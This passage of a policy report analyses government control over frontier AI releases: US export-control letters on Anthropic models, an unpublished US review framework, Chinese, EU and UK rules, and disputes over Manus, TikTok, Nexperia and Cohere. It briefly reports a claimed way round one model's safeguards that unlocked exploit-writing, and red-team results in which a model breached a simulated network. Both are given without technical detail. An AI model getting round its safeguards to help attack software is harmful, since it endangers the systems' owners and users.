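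The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press accounts that an American company had warned senior officials about a way round the models' safeguards. The method reportedly unlocked the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

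Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown found nothing in that letter about Fable 5, although the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, says it covered both models. On 30 June Commerce lifted the control on Fable 5, and the model came back the next day. The institute attributes the easing to progress on safeguards and in addressing the risk of the models reaching hostile users. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* says that Fable 5 returned after Anthropic introduced nationality checks. If so, Anthropic's customers now face a lasting condition, but the other published accounts don't mention such checks.

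### Was the letter lawful?

The US Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on its own export regulations, which let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers see a gap in each step of the argument. Commerce first has to show that the model is something its rules cover. The rules cover "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the June letter does not identify that other item. The letter applied to the models themselves, whereas the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, applied to model weights.

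Commerce must also show that an export takes place. A customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

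The last gap is that the provision is about particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown does accept that the public record gives some basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services.

Legion, a legal AI company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond the government's statutory authority. Such challenges are hard to bring because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the Commerce Department acted outside its powers or breached the Constitution. The department lifted the control on Fable 5 a week after Legion sued, so the courts may never settle whether remote access to a model is an export.

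### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the change. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part in the discussions. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that this sort of access process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

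Officials completed the framework in early August and briefed a few companies, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

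Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), drawing on Axios's sources, reports that the government reviews closed models in secure environments, that the developer's own staff face limits on using a model during the 30 days, and that open-source models are exempt. If so, an American developer could avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which is the only form of release that cannot be reversed.

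### Does this amount to licensing?

A licensing system normally has a legal ban and an official who can lift it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came under such a system on 12 June, when it became unlawful for Anthropic to let a foreigner use them without a licence. No law stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone, and the dispute is about whether the company had a real choice.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step creates a licensing regime. But he argues that together the steps let the President set the standards that models must meet, choose who gets them early and decide when the public can have them. Two weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the government forced a competitor's models off the market, which Conner treats as an implicit threat to every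 developer. People on the right have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto pre-approval regime, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor much the same.

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports this denial, but also cites two people who said that officials were choosing which organisations could have the newest models. The order's wording supports the denial. According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute. But the letter to Anthropic cited a statute, and it took effect within hours, before any court could consider it.

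No developer has publicly refused a request and launched anyway, so nobody knows whether the government would back down or send another letter. Given what happened to Anthropic, a careful developer would treat the request as a condition of release, even though it can't read the criteria and has no right of appeal. A foreign investor before CFIUS has fixed deadlines and can at least challenge the procedure in court, as Suirui did.

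Anthropic objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Conner also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

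### China

China controls what its public can use and, increasingly, what its companies can send abroad. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow interim measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other agencies. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. A companion standard from 2024 calls for providers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them about political content. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The measures don't apply to companies that don't offer a model to the mainland public.

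The system is called registration, but a service can't lawfully open to the public without registering, so it works as permission to release. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, calls this a veto and warns that US government reviews could become one too.

The export side is newer. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the main exemptions:

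- A foreign customer could use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface without the developer needing a licence. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need one.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or papers, would be exempt. Other open-source exports would get a simplified licence.

The ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until a final list replaces the draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

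The American letter treated sending a model's answer to a foreigner as an export, while China's draft would control transfers of the model itself but not its online use. Under the draft, Moonshot could sell a German bank online access to a restricted model hosted in China, but would need Beijing's permission to install the model in the bank's data centre in Frankfurt.

### The European Union

The EU does not require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. A developer whose model meets the AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk" must tell the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the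 EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission could not enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate models through a programming interface or deeper access, including to source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can also be imposed for withholding documents or access. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion for refusing to let the AI Office evaluate a model.

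In May, when European regulators and banks still lacked full access to Mythos, the European Commission signalled that it could demand access to models such as Mythos from August, according to Report.az's Russian-language article *European Commission steps up pressure on Anthropic* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials had already met Anthropic four or five times.

The duties apply only to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a developer can avoid them by not releasing a model there.

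### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law requiring government approval to release a frontier model. AISI, a government body set up in 2023, routinely tests advanced models before launch with developers' consent, but it can't demand access to a model or stop a release. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. It had introduced no bill by the end of 2025, and AISI still relied on developers' voluntary cooperation in September 2026.

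### Disputes that have happened

American rules have already kept models from European and British officials. Neither dispute quite counted as a conflict under the overlap test, which requires that no arrangement satisfy both governments' terms.

The European dispute was about Mythos. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reports that at the start of June the EU's cybersecurity agency became the first EU body to get access. The letter to Anthropic came less than two weeks later. Regnier responded that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen raised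 the ban with the Trump administration. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access.

Throughout June, only the United States had a binding rule. The Commission wanted access but could not compel it until 2 August, 51 days after the letter. Anthropic could therefore obey Washington without breaking European law, but Europeans went without the model. The same letter today could put a developer in a harder position, because the Commission can now compel access.

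In September the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, saying only a set of American organisations had access, but AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

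The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the points the unpublished framework leaves unclear.

The accounts differ on what the Americans asked for. In Politico's version, Britain had to wait until the American review was finished. If that review took 30 days and AISI needed another 21, a developer could satisfy both governments by launching on day 51, three weeks later than the American review alone would require. In the Telegraph's version, developers were to share nothing with AISI before release. If British law required a test before release, no launch date in Britain would satisfy both governments. The companies had to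 choose which government to disappoint, but neither version created a legal conflict, because British testing is voluntary.

### Conflicts that are still only possible

If Washington sent a developer another letter, this time banning foreign access to a model on sale in Europe, the developer could comply by withdrawing the model from the EU, which would also end most of its duties there. But the AI Office could still ask for documents about the model because Europeans had already used it. If those documents described how the developer built the model, American officials could treat them as controlled technology, and the developer would need an American licence to hand them over. If Washington refused the licence, the developer could not avoid the conflict by reorganising its business. The Commission would then have to decide whether to fine the developer for complying with American export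 controls.

The copy held by the developer's European representative could ease the problem, because a document already in Brussels does not have to be exported again from California. The copy would not help if the AI Office asked for anything else, such as a new evaluation of the model.

If the AI Office tells a developer to stop its model from helping attackers break into power grids, and the NSA has classified the test that exposes the flaw, the developer can still repair the model for all its users without telling the AI Office how the attack worked. European officials can then test the repaired model themselves. The two demands conflict only if the AI Office insists on details that the NSA won't release. This is plausible because the AI Act requires developers to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Trump's new AI task force also said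 on 9 October that developers must report security incidents to US authorities. A company can file both reports unless the US government classifies what happened.

The June letter showed that secrecy can hinder a fix even when only one government is involved. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Until 26 June, the directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the two models, including any who would normally have worked on the safeguards.

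Under China's draft export list, a Chinese developer could serve European customers online without a licence, and the EU's AI Office could evaluate its model through the same interface. The developer could no longer comply with both sets of rules if European officials asked for the source code or weights of a restricted model and Beijing refused a licence. The same would be true if a European authority required the service to keep its data inside the Union, because the developer would then have to run the model on European servers, a step the draft controls.

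An American developer that opened a service in mainland China would have to explain its training data and algorithms to Chinese inspectors, and American officials could refuse to license that disclosure under export controls. The leading American developers avoid this problem by not offering their models there.

The United States and China both plan to treat open releases more lightly than closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July, it broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can ask developers to withdraw them. A developer could lawfully publish such a model in China or the United States,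 and the Commission could later ask for its recall. The developer could take down its own download page, but anyone who had already copied the weights could keep running them.

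## What happens when rival governments assert authority over the same AI company?

The best-documented case so far is Manus, which Meta bought in December 2025 and had to give up in 2026 on China's orders. Manus sells an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. It is not a frontier AI developer, since the agent runs on models trained by Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others. But Meta had already absorbed Manus's staff and software when the order came, as the buyer of a frontier developer probably would have.

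### From Beijing to Meta

A Chinese disputes lawyer traces the company's history in an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. The founder, Xiao Hong, started a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was founded in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly wrote the early version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

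Manus released its agent in March 2025. The Californian venture capital firm Benchmark then led a $75 million investment in Manus, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. By May the US Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the outbound investment rules covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, publicly accused Benchmark of subsidising a rival power.

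In July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its team in China from 120 people to 40, according to BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. Neither company published a price. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) says that Meta completed the purchase in late December for around $2 billion. Other press estimates run as high as $2.5 billion. The sellers included the Chinese investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital.

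### The order and the separation

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with laws on export control, technology transfer and outbound investment. In March the authorities called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). Meta maintained that the purchase was lawful.

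The NDRC's security review office published its one-sentence decision on 27 April. According to the state newspaper China Daily (Cheng, 2026, *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project*), the office prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

In June Meta put up a data firewall, shut Manus's staff out of its internal systems and told its own employees to stop using Manus's tools on internal projects, according to the investor site Barchart. The same month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that Manus's early backers were preparing a $2 billion buyback. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of the data generated while Meta owned it. On 1 September it announced that it was independent again and that its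 founders would continue to run it.

Nobody has published a final list of Manus's shareholders. The closest available is a mid-August Nikkei Asia report, relayed in Chinese by Ifeng's *Tencent to become Manus's largest shareholder* (2026), that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund would buy Meta's shares for roughly what Meta had paid, and that Tencent would become the largest shareholder. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) cites Agence France-Presse as reporting that the founders also took part in the buyback.

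Manus's ownership changed again on 8 October, when its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and the three earlier Chinese backers (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The company did not disclose its valuation, but earlier press reports mentioned $4 billion. If that figure includes the new money, the October investors bought about an eighth of the company.

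Meta seems to have recovered little more than the price it paid for Manus, which was about 20 times the company's annual recurring revenue. By June that revenue had reached $400–500 million, so a $2 billion buyback came to only four or five times revenue. Some of the growth came from Meta's own advertising system, however, so the low multiple overstates Meta's loss.

### Did the two governments' terms conflict?

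The Treasury's known inquiry concerned Benchmark's stake in Manus, not Meta's purchase of the company. The Treasury asked for an explanation but didn't order anything. No published American order required Manus to drop its Chinese owners or leave China.

Meta volunteered two promises about its acquisition of Manus. A spokesperson told reporters that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" after the deal and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*, interprets this as a way to fend off American politicians and regulators. Meta probably had a legal reason too. The US outbound investment rules exempt an American buyer that acquires every interest Chinese persons hold in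 a company, if the company no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. Meta's two promises closely fit that exemption, although Meta has not said that it relied on it.

Beijing published no terms under which Meta could have kept Manus. Under the overlap test, this was a prohibition, not a conflict of conditions, because China accepted no arrangement in which Meta was the owner, whatever Washington wanted. It would count as a conflict if Beijing had privately offered to approve the purchase on terms such as keeping the engineers in China, and Meta had refused because of American pressure. No such offer is public. The Chambers analysis argues that a Chinese prohibition usually follows failed talks, but that is an inference from the review procedure, which lets the parties amend a deal or accept conditions before a decision.

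Many in Washington did not want American capital in a Chinese AI company, and Beijing did not want an American company to control one. Keeping Manus in Chinese hands satisfies both, which may be why Washington protested so little. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* found no comment from the White House, the agencies or Congress in the days after the order, and suggests that officials who already had doubts about the deal were badly placed to defend it.

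A smaller American stake might have been allowed under both countries' rules in 2025. A minority investor without special influence doesn't have the "actual control" that triggers a filing in China. Benchmark's lawyers argued that the American rules did not apply because Manus was a "wrapper" around other companies' models and was not technically based in China. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal defines a developer more broadly, which would weaken the wrapper argument. If the Treasury adopts it unchanged, a company that Washington regards as Chinese could not take American money for this kind of work, and Beijing could still stop its sale to an American buyer.

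### What the order contains and what lawyers infer

The order gives no reasons, describes no procedure and names no company. The only clue to its scope is the word "project". O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the regulators were focused on the Chinese business behind the Singapore company. That is plausible, but the order does not define the project, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers the code, the staff, the user data or all three.

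The commerce ministry's January list of laws is official, but it was a list of things to check. The ministry never announced that the deal had broken any of them. Lawyers disagree about how much to read into it:

- Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, written by a partner at the Beijing firm JunHe, infers four motives: technology leaving the country, data leaving the country, an attempt to escape regulation, and a wish to keep a leading AI company out of American hands.
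- The Chambers analysis is more cautious about the first. The nearest entry in China's catalogue of restricted technologies covers AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and the public record doesn't show that Manus's agent falls under it.
- O'Melveny points out that export and data rules would not have let officials reverse a change of ownership. A competition case might have, but the authority would have had to find competitive harm and publish its reasoning.

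These points suggest that officials chose security review because it would let them undo the whole deal at once without explaining why.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to the Chinese state broadcaster, later gave an explanation for the decision in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, which Geopolitechs summarises in English. According to the commentary, Manus developed using Chinese resources, recast itself as Singaporean under American pressure, and sold itself to foreign capital in a way that sidestepped Chinese review. A Chinese lawyer quoted in it said that Meta would have gained actual control of important information technology, so the companies should have filed before closing. The commentary is better evidence of official thinking than a foreign law firm's guess, but it isn't a legal finding, and a later buyer could not hold the NDRC to it.

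### Why the move to Singapore did not help

China's review covers indirect investment, so Manus's registration in Singapore did not exempt its sale to Meta. The Chambers analysis reconstructs the argument in three steps. Manus began as research by a Beijing company, which gives China a territorial link. The product, technology and team stayed much the same after the move to Singapore, so the Singapore business was a continuation of the Beijing one. Meta's purchase would have given a foreign company control of that business, and this brought the earlier move under review as well.

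The second step is the weak point because every company founded in China has a history there, and neither the law nor the order specifies how many years, engineers or lines of code abroad would end the connection. Manus had also left a good deal behind, including the 40 remaining staff.

Manus had passed a different test in America. Benchmark's lawyers concluded that it was not a Chinese company because its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its staff were spread over four countries and its data was stored outside China. Two governments can each apply their own law correctly and still disagree about a company's nationality, because no treaty or common rule settles the question.

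Legal authority would have meant little without a way to enforce it. An American court could put Jupiter Systems under a receiver because the company was in California. China had no equivalent hold on the shares of Manus, a Singapore company owned by Meta. But Manus's two founders were in China and could not leave, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year in advertising revenue from China, which Semafor suggests Meta was reluctant to risk. Beijing would have much more trouble enforcing such an order against a similar company whose founders had stayed abroad and whose buyer sold nothing in China.

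Singapore seems to have taken no formal part. Its Significant Investments Review Act, in force since 2024, mainly covers companies that ministers have designated as critical, and the first nine were mostly energy and defence engineering businesses. Singapore therefore had little reason to review the sale, and a Chinese order addressed to the parties did not depend on a Singaporean court. A company hoping that a third country will shield it may find that the host government has neither the power nor the wish to take its side.

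### How the parties took Manus apart

The order came 119 days after Manus announced the sale, and Manus announced its independence 127 days after the order. By April, Manus's staff had joined Meta's AI team and its former shareholders had been paid. Fortune (2026) noted this and asked how Meta could unwind the deal at all.

The shares were the simplest part because three of the investors that had sold in December already knew the company and had money and a reason to buy back in. If they had refused, Meta would have needed another buyer that Beijing accepted, and the price could have fallen far below $2 billion.

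Separating the two companies' systems took longer. Meta had to move its projects from Manus's tools to its own software, while Manus had to run without Meta's systems. Some users had to back up their work before Manus deleted it, then restore it after an interruption. Manus set no deadline for restoring the data.

Knowledge can't be returned. For about five months, Manus's employees had access to Meta's internal systems and Meta's engineers worked with Manus's technology, so knowledge passed in both directions. Beijing objected to Chinese know-how passing to an American company, but the remedy it ordered sent roughly a hundred people who had worked inside Meta to a company whose largest shareholder is reportedly Tencent. In September Manus launched Cue, an app for building personal agents, and Meta has a similar product called Muse, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus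 de 500 millions de dollars*. Many companies are building such agents, so the resemblance doesn't prove that either side kept something it should have given back, but it shows how hard it would be for an outsider to check.

Undoing an acquisition would be harder if the target were a frontier developer. Suppose the buyer had spent four months training its next model on the target's data, or on answers from the target's model. To undo the deal fully, the buyer would have to delete that new model, which might have cost far more than the acquisition. Meta faced nothing on that scale, because Manus mainly combined and adjusted models that other companies had trained.

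### TikTok

TikTok is a video app, not an AI developer, but the dispute over it centred on an AI system, the algorithm that picks each user's videos. In August 2020 President Trump ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business. Two weeks later China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so a sale including the algorithm would need Beijing's permission.

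Congress turned the American demand into law in April 2024. Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, app stores and hosting companies could not carry TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. After a sale, Chinese holders had to own less than 20%, and the American business could not have an operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025, and Trump then postponed enforcement several times while the governments negotiated.

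Taken literally, the American and Chinese demands left few ways to sell TikTok. An American buyer needed an algorithm independent of ByteDance, and China could refuse to let ByteDance transfer its own. The buyer could have written a new one, but the existing algorithm was much of what made the app worth buying.

The deal that closed on 22 January 2026 got round this by separating ownership of the algorithm from control of its use. ByteDance kept the algorithm and licensed a copy to a new American joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data in the cloud of the software company Oracle. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15% of the venture, ByteDance holds 19.9%, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1%. China could approve a licence without approving a sale, and ByteDance's stake is just below the American limit.

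Whether the licence meets the American ban on cooperation is debatable. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, worried in 2025 that the new company would keep relying on ByteDance's algorithm. But the act lets the President decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already declared that this one did. The licence therefore worked partly because the American government read its own condition generously. The arrangement also took 21 months from the passage of the act.

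A licence solved the TikTok dispute because the governments cared about different things. Washington's main worry was who could influence what Americans see and who held their data, while Beijing's was the ownership of Chinese technology. In the Manus case, commentary from Beijing objected to any transfer of the technology and the team to Americans. A licence to Meta would have left Tencent and the other holders in place, but it would still have sent the technology abroad, without giving Meta the people it was paying for.

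### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in cars and many other products, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch and Chinese governments have both issued orders about Nexperia's operations, and neither has fully backed down.

In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency supply law to stop Nexperia from shifting operations to China. In October the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed Wingtech's voting rights as shareholder under independent administration. Jacobs reports in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* that China responded on 4 October by stopping exports of Nexperia's finished chips. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, so carmakers were soon short of parts.

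China and the Netherlands partly settled their dispute in November 2025, when China eased its export ban and the Dutch minister suspended his order. But the court measures stayed in force, and the company split. Its Chinese arm declared itself independent, and the European head office stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, because of unpaid bills. According to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026), the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation in February 2026, and the Chinese arm was making its own chips by March. In September the Chinese arm's head said it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain in China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

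A Chinese court may now issue an order that directly conflicts with a Dutch one. In May a court in Dongguan accepted Wingtech's suit against Nexperia and three of its managers under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion) and the reversal of the Dutch measures, or else the transfer of Nexperia to Wingtech free of charge. If the Chinese court orders the managers to reverse measures that a Dutch court has imposed, they can't obey both courts. So far, this is Wingtech's demand as a claimant, not a condition set by a government.

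Nexperia has begun its own case in Amsterdam, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries and alleging that they built a rival supply chain. Wingtech disputes the claim (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). On 15 November, Wingtech announced that the Enterprise Chamber had placed new restrictions on its dealings with Nexperia and its management, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. By then Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% since January.

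Nexperia could split because each half had something the other needed, and both could find substitutes with enough time and money. Two halves of an AI developer would need much less from each other. If the laboratories in two countries each held a copy of the weights, both could immediately keep running and improving the same model, and neither government would have kept the technology from the other.

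### Founders, investors and Beijing's reply

Start-ups founded in China have responded by dropping plans to move abroad for foreign investment or partnerships, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. That was an early reaction, and nobody has counted how many companies have done so. Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that founders had assumed moving there would free them from China's requirements, and that the Manus case showed they were wrong.

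It has become harder for investors to cash out. A venture fund makes its money when a company is sold or lists on a stock exchange, and the Manus order puts sales to foreign buyers in doubt for any AI company with Chinese origins. China's securities regulator has also tightened its approach to "red chip" structures, in which a Chinese business lists through a holding company registered abroad, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) warns American funds and the institutions that invest in them that the decision affects holdings they already have. O'Melveny suggests that buyers of important Chinese technology consider going to the NDRC before closing, which Meta and Manus did not do. Buyers would then get an answer while the business is still separate, but they would also invite a review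 that might otherwise never happen.

Beijing denies that it is closing the country to foreign business. From the day of the order onward, commentaries in state media said the block marked a security boundary and pointed out that the United States, the European Union and Japan also screen investments. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, noted that China's list of sectors closed to foreigners keeps getting shorter. Yuyuan Tantian added that financing, expansion abroad and international cooperation would not suffer if companies respected the red lines.

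The law allows foreign minority stakes, but a fund will pay less for a stake it can sell only to Chinese buyers or through a listing that Beijing permits. Manus has had no trouble raising money on those terms. All the investors named in its October round have Chinese roots, and the company is setting up teams to build products for the Chinese market, which Meta had promised Manus would leave. In June, Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China as a step towards a Hong Kong listing. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the process would not begin before 2027.

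## What happens when the governments are allies or partners?

Governments on good terms can bargain over a company before a deal closes, and can offer money, public contracts and computing chips as well as permission. In recent deals, for example, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha agreed to combine, with ministers from both countries on stage, and state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi have bought into the leading American developers while the US government sought their investment.

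### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells language models that businesses and governments can run on their own servers. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg the same year, was once Germany's main hope in AI. Neither builds the most capable models. Marchandon, in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, notes that Aleph Alpha had stepped back from frontier models to focus on software that helps customers use AI. Cohere reported $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, show less than €1 million in revenue. The case is therefore evidence of how friendly governments treat a national champion one step below the frontier. They would probably bargain harder over a company whose models could break into power grids.

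In February 2026, before the deal was announced, the digital ministers of Canada and Germany, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI in Munich and launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In April both ministers appeared in Berlin with the two companies to announce the combination, and Wildberger joked that the new company had German-Canadian citizenship.

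Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the shares, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026). The companies call the deal a merger, but a person familiar with it told the Canadian outlet BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, according to Riehl's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026).

They signed a binding agreement on 16 September, subject to "final regulatory approvals", and expected to close by the end of the year. In mid-November the deal was in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). The companies have not named the regulators concerned, and press coverage up to late November mentions neither an approval nor a condition. Either could exist without having been reported, because Germany's economics ministry, which screens foreign purchases,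 does not normally publish its decisions on individual deals.

### What each government asked for

Both governments obtained their published terms as investors. On 29 October Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, paid in stages while the company reports on its progress. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists what Cohere promised in return. Four weeks later the German digital ministry confirmed that the federal government would take a stake for a symbolic €1, though the stake carries extensive special rights, according to *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

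| Matter | Canada | Germany | Do the terms fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Cohere stays incorporated in Canada | No published demand | Yes |
| Headquarters | Cohere keeps its Canadian headquarters | The company plans a second one in Berlin | Yes, while neither government insists on the only one |
| Jobs | At least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030 | Cohere commits to securing jobs in Germany; no published number | Yes, if the company grows |
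| Research | Partnerships in Canada, openings for students and graduates | Cohere commits to securing research and development; Heidelberg becomes a research centre | Yes |
| Computing and investment | At least C$1.7 billion of extra computing in Canada by 2030 | Investment in Germany; a partnership with the German cloud service STACKIT | Yes, if there is enough money |
| Influence | An equity stake and a "seat at the table" | Special rights attached to a €1 stake | Unknown |
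| Models and other intellectual property | Not on the published list | No published demand | Unknown |

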